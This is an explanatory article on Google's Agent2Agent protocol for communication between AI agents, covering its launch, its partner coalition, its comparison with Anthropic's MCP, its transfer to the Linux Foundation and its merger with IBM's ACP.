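# Google's Agent2Agent protocol: its launch, its partner coalition and its move to the Linux Foundation

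## What Google launched in April 2025 and how the protocol works

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets AI agents from different companies communicate. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, with the help of tools or other agents. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025. In June 2025 it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that hosts open-source projects and standards. The Agentic AI Foundation, a body for agent projects within the Linux Foundation, has hosted A2A since August 2026.

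### The pairing problem

Suppose a company runs a scheduling agent from one vendor and an expenses agent from another. Each agent has its own message format, login and way of reporting that a job is finished. Before the two can work together, a programmer has to write code that translates between them, and that code won't work for a third agent.

A group of n agents has up to n(n−1)/2 pairings. Ten agents have up to 45, and an eleventh adds up to ten more. With a shared protocol, each agent needs one implementation, so ten agents need ten in total.

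The 45 is an upper bound, since few companies need every agent to reach every other. If one central agent calls nine specialists, there are only nine connections to write, and the protocol saves no work when only that company is counted. The saving then comes from reuse, because each vendor implements the protocol once for all its customers.

Developers also had a simpler workaround: they could wrap an agent as a tool, a function that another agent calls with fixed inputs. *What is A2A*, a page of the project's documentation, argues that this limits what agents can do, using the example of a trip that needs separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. A flight agent may need to ask which airport the traveller prefers, and a plain function call has no natural place for that question.

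A protocol is a set of rules for such exchanges that cover what a message looks like, which side sends what, and how errors are reported. An open specification is a published document that sets out these rules for anyone to read and implement. A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that follows the specification, so developers don't have to write the message handling themselves. The A2A project's SDK for the Go programming language, *a2a* (2026), provides types for tasks and messages and functions that create them.

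Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Google presented A2A as a complement to MCP, for connecting one agent to another.

### The announcement

Google employees Rao Surapaneni, Miku Jha, Michael Vakoc and Todd Segal signed the launch post, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2025), which named more than 50 partner companies and released the protocol as open source. The licence was Apache 2.0, according to noze's *A2A*, an account of the launch. This licence lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and sell the code, and it includes a patent licence from the contributors.

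The protocol was a draft at launch. Google promised a production-ready version later in 2025, but the first stable version, 1.0, didn't arrive until March 2026.

The post listed five design principles. "Embrace agentic capabilities" means that agents should cooperate as agents, even when they share no memory, tools or context. A remote agent can ask a question, refuse a job or return the result in pieces. "Build on existing standards" means using HTTP, the protocol of the web; JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another machine with a text message; and server-sent events, which let a server send updates over an open connection. A company can therefore run A2A traffic through the web infrastructure it already has.

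Google called the protocol "secure by default" and promised support for the same range of login methods as OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web services. The label slightly overstates the protocol's security. Version 1.0 requires encrypted connections in production, but the security fields in an agent's public description are optional, so a developer can publish a valid description with no login requirement.

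"Support for long-running tasks" covers work that takes hours or days, often because a person has to step in. Many of the mechanisms described below exist for such tasks. "Modality agnostic" means that the protocol can handle more than text. Google mentioned audio and video streaming in the launch post, but version 1.0 has more limited support for both, through references to files.

### One exchange, step by step

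In A2A, the agent that asks for work is called the client agent, and the one that does it is called the remote agent. The field and state names here come from version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, and many differ from those in guides written in 2025.

The client starts by fetching the remote agent's Agent Card, a JSON file (structured text with labelled fields) that is normally at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain. A client can also get the card from a registry, or a developer can configure it by hand. The `supportedInterfaces` field lists the addresses where the agent accepts calls. The `skills` field lists what the agent can do, giving each skill an identifier, a description, tags and, optionally, example requests. A2A standardises where a client finds these descriptions, but they are written in ordinary prose whose meaning it doesn't standardise,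 so the client's own model or its developer has to match a job to a skill.

The card's `securitySchemes` field describes the available login methods, which may be an API key, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS. The `securityRequirements` field sets out which of them a caller must use. The specification's own sample card still uses that field's older name, `security`, so anyone who copies the sample will get the wrong name. The client obtains its credential outside A2A and attaches it to every request. A provider can also sign the card so that clients can detect tampering.

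Next, the client calls `SendMessage`. A message has an identifier, a role (`ROLE_USER` for the client, `ROLE_AGENT` for the remote agent) and one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one type of content: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.

The remote agent can answer a quick request with a message, which ends the exchange. For anything longer it creates a task, a unit of work with its own `id`, a status and a `contextId` that ties related tasks together. *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, suggests using a timer to choose between the two. For example, a booking agent starts a timer when it looks up a flight's status. If the airline's system answers in time, the agent replies with a message. Otherwise it opens a task.

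A task is always in one of these states, apart from a ninth value, `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED`, for an unknown state:

| State | Meaning | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Wait or cancel |
| `TASK_STATE_WORKING` | Work is under way | Wait or cancel |
| `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` | Paused for more information | Send a message with the same `taskId` |
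| `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` | Paused for authorisation | Arrange the authorisation, negotiate or refuse |
| `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` | Finished successfully | Collect the results |
| `TASK_STATE_FAILED` | Ended with an error | Start a new task |
| `TASK_STATE_CANCELED` | Stopped before completion | Start a new task |
| `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` | The remote agent declined the work | Try another agent |

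A remote agent may discover during a task that it needs an access token for another service, or a person's approval before it deletes something. It then moves the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` with a message about what it needs. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way, and the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can grant it. The credential should normally go straight to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel, because every agent along the chain could read it if it were passed back down in A2A messages.

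Agents return results as artifacts. An artifact has an identifier and is made of the same kinds of parts as a message, so it can be a document, an image or a table of data. The specification separates artifacts from messages because a client that loses its connection may permanently miss some messages, and it should not lose results too. Once a task has completed, failed, been canceled or been rejected, it accepts no further messages. A follow-up request starts a new task, which can carry the old `contextId`.

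### Waiting for the result

By default, `SendMessage` does not return until the task ends or pauses. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) calls this sane for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, and suspects it whenever calls time out. Ghumare follows the specification's settings table, which makes waiting the default unless the client sets `returnImmediately` to true, but the specification's description of the operation requires an immediate return.

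A client that does not wait on the line can follow the task in three ways.

Polling means calling `GetTask` repeatedly. It works with any agent and through strict firewalls, but it is wasteful. A client that checks a two-day task once a minute makes 2,880 requests, nearly all of which return the same state as the one before.

With streaming, the client holds a connection open and the remote agent sends state changes and pieces of artifacts in real time. This is useful when a person is watching the task's progress on a screen. If the connection drops, the client can call `SubscribeToTask` to open a new stream, which starts with the task's current state.

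With a webhook, the client registers its own web address and the remote agent sends a request there when something changes, so neither side has to keep a connection open for two days. The client needs an address that the remote agent can reach, and it has to handle duplicate notices. A malicious client could register an address inside the remote agent's own network and use the agent to probe that network, so the specification advises agents to refuse private addresses.

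Streaming and webhooks are optional, and the card's `capabilities` field shows whether an agent offers them.

### Three bindings

The specification defines three standard ways, called bindings, to carry the same operations. With JSON-RPC, the client sends every call to one address and puts the name of the operation, such as `GetTask`, in the body. gRPC uses a compact binary format and suits heavy traffic between servers. HTTP with JSON gives each operation its own path, as an ordinary web service does, so `GetTask` becomes `GET /tasks/{id}`.

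An agent that offers more than one binding must provide the same functions over each. The card lists them in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. But an agent does not have to offer all three bindings. A client that supports only JSON-RPC cannot call an agent that offers only gRPC, even though both implement A2A correctly. One implementation per agent is therefore enough only when the agents share a binding.

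### Google's example: hiring a software engineer

The launch post illustrated A2A with a hiring manager who asks an agent to find candidates for a software engineering job. The agent passes the search to specialised agents and brings back suggestions. The manager then has it schedule interviews, and afterwards another agent helps with background checks. Google described this in a paragraph of prose, without any calls. In version 1.0, a sourcing agent for the job might publish this card:

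```json
{
  "name": "Candidate Sourcing Agent",
  "description": "Finds candidates who match a job listing.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://sourcing.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
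  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "source-engineers",
    "name": "Source software engineers",
    "description": "Returns a shortlist for a role, location and skill set.",
    "tags": ["hiring", "software"]
  }]
}
```

The exchange could then run like this:

1. The manager's agent, which is the client, fetches the card, matches the job to `source-engineers` and obtains an access token from the sourcing company.
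2. It calls `SendMessage` with the job listing as a text part and the location and required skills as a data part. It sets `returnImmediately` to true and registers a webhook.
3. The sourcing agent returns a task in `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` and soon moves it to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.
4. The listing does not mention remote work. The sourcing agent moves the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` with a question, and the webhook delivers it. The client puts the question to the manager and sends the answer in a second `SendMessage` with the same `taskId`.
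5. The task reaches `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The client calls `GetTask` and collects an artifact with five names and a short profile of each.
6. The manager wants three more people like the second candidate. The finished task accepts no more messages, so the client opens a new one with the same `contextId`.
7. After the interviews the client fetches the card of a background-check agent at another company and sends it the chosen name. That task pauses in `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` until the candidate has given consent.

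Scheduling the interviews may not involve A2A at all. If the manager's agent has access to a calendar, it can book them through MCP.

### What the client cannot see

In this exchange, the manager's agent receives a card, some messages, a series of task states and an artifact. It does not receive the sourcing agent's instructions, its memory, its model's name or the list of databases it searched. The specification calls such an agent "opaque", and Ghumare treats this opacity as the design constraint behind the parts of A2A that look excessive. Because the client cannot see inside the remote agent, the card and the task have to provide everything the client needs to follow the work.

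Competing firms have good reason to want this opacity. The sourcing company earns its money from its candidate data and its method of ranking people, and a less opaque protocol could expose both to customers who may also be rivals. Opacity also lets the company change its model or its suppliers without breaking anyone's connection, as long as the card stays accurate.

The drawback falls on the customer, because `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` means only that the sourcing agent has reported success, and nothing in the protocol checks the report. The artifact would look the same if the ranking had marked down older applicants. A signature on the card can confirm who published it, but not that the agent is good at the skills it lists. To judge that, the manager has to rely on contracts, audits and the vendor's record, as any buyer of an outside service does.

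## The partner coalition and the claim to complement MCP

A shared protocol is of little use to a customer whose vendors don't support it, so Google recruited vendors before the launch. Surapaneni and colleagues counted more than 50 partners, named 50 of them, and quoted executives from 45 of those.

### Who signed up

The best-known partners sell business software. Salesforce's products hold customer records, SAP's hold accounts and supply chains, ServiceNow's handle IT requests, and Workday's and UKG's handle staff and payroll. Several already offered their own agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and SAP's Joule. Others store and move data (MongoDB, Elastic, Neo4j, Confluent) or monitor running software (Datadog, New Relic, Chronosphere). Fourteen of the 50 were consultancies or IT-services firms, among them Accenture, Deloitte and McKinsey. Cohere was the only well-known developer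 of large language models in the group.

Google did not name Microsoft, AWS, IBM, OpenAI or Anthropic as partners, or quote anyone from them. Two days after the launch, the cloud-hosting company Koyeb noted in *A2A and MCP* (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. The coalition included the makers of much of the office software that agents would need to access, but few of the companies whose models and clouds run the agents.

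### What the partners promised

Few of the 45 executives promised to build anything, and none gave a date. Articul8's chief executive went furthest, saying the company was making A2A a "first-class citizen" in ModelMesh, its system for coordinating agents. Salesforce claimed to be "leading with A2A standard support" but didn't say what already worked. UiPath, which sells automation software, spoke of adopting the protocol. DataStax would only "explore" how A2A could support Langflow, its agent-building tool. SAP committed to "collaborating", with a connection to Joule as a later goal.

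Most of the others simply expressed approval. Cognizant's chief technology officer for AI praised agent interoperability without mentioning A2A. The endorsements from PwC, Capgemini, EPAM and KPMG came from people who manage the relationship with Google, all of whom had Google Cloud in their job titles. One reader on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, wrote that the endorsements "somehow made this seem worse". Surapaneni acknowledged to VentureBeat that adoption had not reached a tipping point, even with more than 50 partners.

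The partners said little about their commercial motives, but some can be guessed. A business-software vendor loses ground if its customers work through another company's agent. With A2A, SAP can keep its data and methods inside its own agent and still sell that agent's work to a customer who starts from Google's interface. Monitoring firms probably expected that more agents would give them more traffic to monitor. The consultancies' interest is less obvious, since a common protocol removes some of the custom code that clients pay them to write. Presumably they expected larger agent projects to make up for the lost work. Cohere's executive stressed private systems cut off from the internet. As a smaller model developer, Cohere also has reason to want a protocol that doesn't tie customers to the biggest supplier. Google could gain a foothold in companies that had bought most of their software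 elsewhere.

### Microsoft's support in May 2025

Microsoft, whose absence had been the largest gap in the partner coalition, announced its support for A2A on 7 May 2025. *Empowering multi-agent apps with the open Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol* (2025) promised to bring A2A to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents, and to Copilot Studio, which also serves people who aren't professional programmers. Foundry customers could then build workflows that connected their own agents to partners' tools, and agents made in Copilot Studio could call agents on other companies' platforms. Each call would pass through Microsoft's safeguards, including its login system, content filter and audit logs. Microsoft also joined the A2A working group on GitHub.

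Microsoft's announcement was closer to a product plan than most of the launch statements, although the company said only that the public preview would arrive "soon". Developers could already try a small sample in which two local agents planned a trip and converted currencies, but it didn't test the harder case of agents at two different companies. The announcement mattered mainly because of Microsoft's reach. By the company's own count, more than 230,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio, including 90% of the Fortune 500.

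Some launch partners also gave more detail about their plans that month. Lin and Skinner (2025), in *What's new with Agents*, reported for Google that SAP was adding A2A to Joule so that users could call outside agents without leaving it. Zoom also announced support. According to Smith (2025), in *Google Advances Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol, Gains Microsoft and SAP Backing*, the login-services company Auth0 was preparing sample agents that showed how to authenticate a remote agent. AWS and Cisco joined in June, when Google transferred the protocol to the Linux Foundation.

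### Google's case for two protocols

When A2A appeared, MCP was five months old and spreading quickly, and OpenAI had adopted it two weeks earlier. Google therefore had to explain why developers needed another protocol. Surapaneni told VentureBeat that A2A sits at "a higher layer of abstraction" than MCP's links to tools and data.

Google's documentation illustrated this with a car repair shop, an example that Koyeb reprinted. The shop's agents use MCP to operate equipment with precise commands, such as one to raise a platform by two metres. A customer uses A2A to tell the agents that the car is making a rattling noise. The agents can then ask for a picture of the left wheel, change the plan when they learn of a fluid leak, and use A2A to deal with a parts supplier.

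In its launch post, Google promised collaboration without limiting an agent to a "tool". It repeated the point a year later in *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, which warns that treating an agent like an API (a fixed programming interface) "severely limits its potential".

Google adopted MCP in the same week. Its new Agent Development Kit supported MCP, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced plans to support it in the Gemini models. Koyeb interpreted this as hedging. But Google would also have adopted MCP if it believed that developers needed both protocols, so the decision doesn't show whether Koyeb was right.

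### The case against a separate protocol

Google's claim that A2A complements MCP depends on a clear line between agents and tools, and several critics doubted that there was one. Solomon Hykes, the chief executive of Dagger and formerly of Docker, wrote of the two protocols, "In theory they can coexist, in practice I foresee a tug of war". He argued that developers have energy for only so many ecosystems.

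*Agent-Agent interfaces and Google's new A2A protocol*, by the agent software company Portia AI, gave examples of the overlap between tools and agents. The same research agent may behave like a slow search tool for one query and ask clarifying questions for the next. A tool may run for hours, for instance when it trains a model. Conversation doesn't cleanly separate agents from tools either, because a tool can return an error naming a missing detail, and the caller can supply it and try again.

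Portia AI predicted that A2A would spread more slowly than MCP. Many developers already needed to connect agents to existing services, and MCP let each provider build one integration for all agents. Far fewer had agents that needed to talk to another company's agents. Portia AI expected developers to put agents inside MCP tools in the short term, and it expected MCP to grow to cover that use as well.

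A commenter on Hacker News was harsher, writing that A2A "solves a marketing problem" for Google and wrongly predicting that it wouldn't be around in six months. An engineer on the A2A project replied that companies were buying agents from several vendors that shared no tools, memory or context. Modelling a tax-preparation agent as hundreds of tools would be impractical, because it might have to weigh many options and ask each user for different documents.

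The engineer was right about the hundreds of tools, but a developer can wrap the whole agent as a single tool that accepts a request in ordinary language. In an example from AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 1*, an HR agent looks up employees' skills by calling an MCP tool named `employeeQueries`, whose only input is a written question. Behind that tool, another agent uses its own model and database tools to find the answer. The HR agent receives only the tool's description and the reply, so the second agent stays about as opaque as a remote agent in A2A.

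AWS published endorsements of MCP from partner companies alongside the example. Three of the endorsers, from Confluent, Elastic and LangChain, had also endorsed A2A in Google's launch post. Elastic's executive now looked forward to a "unified MCP standard" that would cover communication between agents as well as tools. Vendors could evidently praise both protocols with little downside, which is one more reason to give the launch statements limited weight.

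The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected more generally to agents calling other firms' agents. He compared it to a person having ChatGPT turn bullet points into an email, which the recipient has ChatGPT turn back into bullet points. If the comparison is fair, the objection applies to agents calling each other over MCP as much as over A2A.

### MCP's move towards agents

O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch* (2025) described A2A as adding features that the original MCP specification had left out, such as cards that describe an agent. MCP's maintainers could add such features too, and David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, was already thinking about agents. *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025) discussed a program that is a server to the application above it and a client of other MCP servers below it. Developers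 could join such programs into chains or graphs of agents. Soria Parra said that prototypes had existed before MCP's public release.

By July 2025 Microsoft's own engineers were arguing that agents could communicate with each other over MCP. Microsoft's *Can You Build Agent2Agent Communication on MCP?* (2025) supplies working code for a travel agent and a research agent that run as MCP tools and can report progress, ask the user questions and resume after a lost connection. Eight days later, with *Building AI Agents with the A2A .NET SDK* (2025), the company released software for building A2A agents in .NET, its programming platform, so it was evidently keeping both options open.

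MCP's maintainers then added a feature called Tasks for work that takes longer than an ordinary tool call, such as preparing a long report. It first appeared as an experiment in the November 2025 specification. The following March, the Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* made agent communication one of four priorities and listed gaps in Tasks, including what a client should do when a task fails temporarily. AWS contributed a redesigned version, which became an official extension in the release of 28 July 2026, as the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

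In MLOps Community's *What an Anthropic Engineer Thinks About MCP* (2026), MCP co-creator Soria Parra called Tasks a poor name because people didn't understand that "it does agent-to-agent communication effectively". Soria Parra added that the format was still open to question and that the maintainers were experimenting with it.

This pace of change caused problems for developers who had followed Microsoft's 2025 example. The example relied on protocol sessions to resume after a lost connection, and the July 2026 release removed them. Its research agent used sampling, which lets a tool use the client's model, and the same release marked sampling for eventual removal. Older servers can keep running on the older version, but new ones need a different design.

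### One job, done both ways

Suppose a company's assistant asks a travel firm's agent to book a trip, and the agent must have the price confirmed before it pays. Microsoft's MCP sample simulates such a booking, with a price of $1,200. With A2A 1.0 and with MCP's July 2026 release plus Tasks, the job runs like this:

| Step | Over A2A | Over MCP with Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the service | Fetch the Agent Card and read its skills | Call `tools/list` and read the tool descriptions |
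| Hand over the job | `SendMessage`; the agent returns a task | `tools/call`; the server returns a task |
| Wait | Poll with `GetTask`, or use a stream or webhook if the agent offers one | Poll with `tasks/get` |
| Confirm the price | The task pauses in `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`; the client replies with `SendMessage` | The task pauses in `input_required`; the client replies with `tasks/update` |
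| Finish | The task completes with an artifact | The task completes with a tool result |
| Change the hotel later | Open a new task with the same `contextId` | Make a new call with an identifier that the server issued earlier |

The two versions match almost step for step. A2A still has some practical advantages. Tasks are part of its core, whereas an MCP server can return one only to a client that has declared support for the extension. A2A also has webhooks and a standard address for Agent Cards. But the Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* of August 2026 lists webhooks among its priorities, along with work to make Tasks ready for the main specification. A working group was already developing a description file that clients could read without connecting to the server.

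Portia AI used a restaurant booking to illustrate how the protocols differ in who controls the work. With MCP, the restaurant platform offers separate tools for finding and booking a table, and the customer's agent decides how to combine them. With A2A, the platform's agent takes over the whole job and decides when to ask a question and when the job is done. Developers typically use the protocols this way, but control depends on what the platform exposes. If it wraps its booking agent as one MCP tool, the customer's agent gives up as much control as it would with A2A.

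In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach still considers "complement" an accurate description of A2A's role. It is accurate for the repair shop's platform, because MCP is suited to sending a machine a precise command and A2A's designers never meant to replace it there. For the trip, the protocols are substitutes, and the choice is likely to depend on what a company and its partners already run. A travel firm with an MCP server can add its agent as another tool, and it will find plenty of developers who know the protocol. MCP's main SDKs had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, though such counts usually include automated downloads. A firm whose customers already send work from A2A agents has good reason to offer A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026, when Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) still described them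 as having separate roles.

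## The transfer to the Linux Foundation and the merger with IBM's protocol, June to September 2025

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, eleven weeks after the launch. Until then, Google made the final decisions about a protocol that it was asking rivals to build into their products. The foundation set up an Agent2Agent project with seven founding companies: Google, AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Two months later, IBM closed its competing protocol and joined the seven companies as the eighth.

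### What Google handed over

*Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists the donated items as the protocol specification, the SDKs and the developer tooling. The Apache 2.0 licence already let competitors use all of these, but they had no say over the official version. A company could have published its own variant of A2A, but agents built on it might not have worked with anyone else's.

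Neither Google nor the Linux Foundation mentioned the trademark or the copyright in their announcements, though Google referred generally to "intellectual property management". The project's rules mention a "Series Agreement" and a "Series Manager", which suggests that A2A is a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, the legal entity that also houses MCP and sets trademark guidelines for it. If so, Google probably assigned the A2A name to that entity.

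Copyright seems to have stayed with whoever wrote the material. Under the A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, contributors of official extensions license their work to the Linux Foundation and everyone who receives it, but don't transfer ownership. If the same principle covers the core specification, Google still owns the copyright in the text it wrote. That would matter little, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. Ownership of the name matters more, since the owner can object when a company sells an incompatible product as "A2A".

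### Why Google gave it away

Google said it transferred A2A to keep it "vendor-agnostic and community-driven". Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, expected the move to secure the protocol's "long-term neutrality, collaboration and governance" (Linux Foundation, 2025). Neither organisation discussed Google's commercial interest in the move. Google charges for models and cloud services but not for A2A, so wide use of the protocol was probably worth more to Google than control of it.

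AWS and Cisco were the newest supporters. AWS, Google's larger competitor in cloud computing, promised "project contributions" without naming a product that would support A2A. Cisco said its Outshift unit was adding A2A to the directory, identity, messaging and monitoring components of AGNTCY, an open-source project for agents that Cisco had started.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that direct competitors stay together only when no single participant is in control. The dates at best partly support the idea that neutrality brought in A2A's supporters. The number of companies behind A2A grew from more than 50 to more than 100 while Google still owned the protocol, and Microsoft announced its support in May. AWS and Cisco fit the argument better because both joined at the transfer, though they might have joined anyway.

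Sources differ on whether Microsoft was a founding member. Waters (2025), in *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability*, reported that it was not listed as one. Google's post names it among the seven companies forming the project, and Microsoft has a seat on the committee that runs it. The confusion may come from Microsoft's own statement, in which it welcomed the project and looked forward to "collaborating", as a company outside the project might.

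### Eight companies with one vote each

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* puts a Technical Steering Committee (TSC) in charge of the protocol's direction, releases and rules for contributors. The seven founding companies and IBM Research each appoint one employee to the committee and can replace that person at any time. Google appointed Todd Segal, who had co-led the protocol's initial development.

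The committee is supposed to work by consensus and vote only when it has to, with one vote per member. A meeting needs a quorum of at least half the members, which is four of the eight, and an ordinary decision needs a majority of those present. Three companies can therefore decide for all eight if only four attend. If everyone attends, a decision takes five votes. An electronic vote held without a meeting also takes five, because it requires a majority of the whole committee. Two clauses of the charter make exceptions to the ordinary meeting rule.

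When IBM joined the seven existing members, the quorum stayed at four and three votes could still carry a decision, but the number needed in an electronic vote rose from four to five.

Under these rules Google can no longer pass a proposal alone, and it can't block one that the others support. Its influence is probably larger than its one-eighth share of the vote, since that share doesn't reflect who drafts the proposals, and Google's engineers wrote the original specification and know it best.

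Under the rules, the company seats are for the project's "startup phase". The committee must then choose a "steady state" composition, perhaps through elections or by giving seats to the technical leads of subprojects. It is due to take effect 18 months after the project's inception, or on 23 December 2026 if counted from the announcement. But the committee can set another date, and the rules don't prevent the eight companies from voting to keep their seats. The A2A Project's *A2A protocol roadmap* of March 2026 contains no plan for a new composition.

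### Who can take part without a seat

All eight companies sell technology to other businesses. Banks and hospitals that use agents have no guaranteed seat, and neither do small software firms, universities or public regulators. More than ninety of the companies that Google counted as supporters in June 2025 had no vote.

Anyone can contribute code or documentation. If the TSC agrees, a contributor can become a maintainer, with permission to change the project's files. The TSC intends its meetings to be public and makes recordings available. The project has a public chat on Discord, but the rules direct significant proposals to GitHub, where people can find them later and have time to comment.

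Outsiders can extend A2A without permission, but they need the project's support to have an extension hosted or made official. For example, a hospital that wants agents to exchange a standard record of a patient's consent could write an extension, publish it and use it with willing partners. If it wanted the A2A project to host the extension, it would have to describe the idea in a public issue and persuade a maintainer to sponsor it. The extension would then start as an experiment. To become official, it would need a production-quality implementation, documentation, evidence of interest and a commitment to maintain it, followed by a majority vote of the Technical Steering Committee.

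Even then, the maintainers of each SDK can decline to support the extension, and those who support it must leave it off by default. The hospital can therefore do nearly all the work itself, but it has no vote on whether the extension becomes official.

### Who decides in MCP

MCP's maintainers announced their own governance model on 31 July 2025, five weeks after the A2A transfer and before MCP had joined a foundation. The model had three levels of leadership: maintainers looked after components such as SDKs, core maintainers guided the specification, and lead maintainers made the final decisions (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

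Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, lead maintainers can veto anyone else's decisions and can appoint or remove core maintainers. The rules use an old open-source nickname for the role, "Benevolent Dictator for Life", and lead maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

MCP has no company seats. Individuals hold its roles without a term limit and keep them when they change employers. Soria Parra would therefore remain a lead maintainer of MCP after leaving Anthropic, and Anthropic would have no right to name a successor. Google, by contrast, would send someone else to A2A's committee if Segal left the company.

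Employees of other companies can advance in the MCP project, but the lead maintainers decide who does. In April 2026, Soria Parra announced that Clare Liguori, an engineer at AWS, was joining the core maintainers and that Den Delimarsky was becoming the second lead maintainer (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

A2A's rules give competing companies more protection from one another. A company worried about Google's plans can try to win a vote on the technical steering committee, whereas a company worried about MCP's direction has to persuade the two people who have the final say. Under MCP's arrangement, someone can always settle a dispute and keep the design coherent, while A2A's committee can deadlock. MCP kept its hierarchy when it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so a foundation can host a standard without dividing the final say among companies.

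### IBM's protocol for BeeAI

IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, before Google announced A2A to address the same problem. ACP was for BeeAI, IBM's open-source platform for finding and running agents built with different software. BeeAI's catalogue included Aider, which helps with programming, and GPT-Researcher, which gathers information and citations.

IBM donated BeeAI, including ACP, to the Linux Foundation later that month, according to *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025). ACP therefore joined the foundation about three months before A2A did, and before Google had publicly announced A2A.

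Accounts of ACP's design conflict, perhaps because IBM changed it early on. IBM Research's *BeeAI now has multiple agents* described a "pre-alpha" protocol that IBM had built on MCP and expected to make independent soon. IBM's *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, by Besen and Gutowska, said the team moved away from MCP because MCP could not stream a reply in small increments, did not define the structure of a message's body and did not let agents on several servers share memory. ACP didn't fully support shared memory either, though the team was working on it.

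The later ACP used REST, a common style of web interface in which each resource has its own address. BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)* demonstrates this with an agent that repeats whatever it receives. A developer requests `/agents` to see which agents are available, then posts the agent's name and a message to `/runs`. The reply contains a run identifier, a session identifier, a status and the repeated message. The developer can do all this from a command line, without an SDK. In early 2025, A2A packaged its calls in JSON-RPC, which takes more work to write by hand.

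ACP also let developers put an agent's description inside its software package, so a catalogue could list the agent while it was switched off. This suits companies that start agents only when they need them. A2A clients normally fetch the Agent Card from a web address, so a server has to be running to supply it, even if the agent is not.

Beyond these differences, the two protocols had much the same parts:

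| Purpose | ACP | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an agent | Agent Manifest | Agent Card |
| Track a job | Run | Task |
| Carry content | Message with one or more parts | Message with one or more parts |
| Pause for information | Await | `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` |
| Connect related exchanges | Session | `contextId` |

Besen and Gutowska's main example would work with either protocol. In it, a manufacturer's agent sends the details of a large custom order to a logistics company's agent to get a delivery estimate, and receives shipping options.

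IBM's Besen and Gutowska also compared the protocols' governance, calling ACP vendor-neutral and A2A "optimized for Google's ecosystem". They worked for a competitor, and A2A's partners would have disputed their description. Once Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, which already hosted ACP, IBM could no longer present neutral governance as ACP's advantage.

### The merger of August 2025

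Kate Blair, who oversaw ACP at IBM Research, and Google's Segal announced the merger on 29 August 2025. They wrote that the ACP team had noticed the similarity between the two protocols when A2A appeared and had begun exploring how to combine the efforts. IBM would wind down ACP's development and contribute its technology and expertise to A2A, and Blair would join the TSC. BeeAI's developers had archived the ACP repository on 27 August, making it read-only.

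According to the BeeAI migration guide, developers who had built on ACP had to replace the ACP SDK with BeeAI's own, change how their agents received and processed messages, and convert the agents' descriptions to a new format. An adapter called `A2AServer` handled much of this for agents made with BeeAI's separate development framework. Another component, `A2AAgent`, let BeeAI applications call A2A agents hosted elsewhere.

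ACP's features are harder to find in A2A. Blair and Segal reported that proposals for bringing some of them over were already on A2A's GitHub page. But A2A had most of the counterparts in the table from its launch, including tasks that pause for input. By version 0.3 in July, it had also gained an HTTP-with-JSON binding that resembles ACP's REST interface. That binding was in place before the merger, though the ACP team may have influenced it during the earlier talks.

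The migration guide turns two ACP features into A2A extensions supplied with BeeAI's SDK: trajectory metadata, which records the reasoning steps and tool calls behind an agent's answer, and citation metadata, which identifies the answer's sources. A BeeAI agent can still send this information, but an ordinary A2A client doesn't have to understand it. Trajectories would also have been an odd requirement for A2A's core, which lets companies keep their agents' workings private. Version 1.0 did not include ACP's packaged descriptions for offline agents among the standard ways to find an Agent Card.

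"Merger" is therefore a loose term, since A2A kept its name, specification and committee while ACP stopped. IBM gained a vote equal to Google's, and its team, which had already built a similar protocol, joined A2A. IBM followed through by turning its BeeAI platform into Agent Stack, a system for deploying agents that runs on A2A (Nicoud, *2025*).

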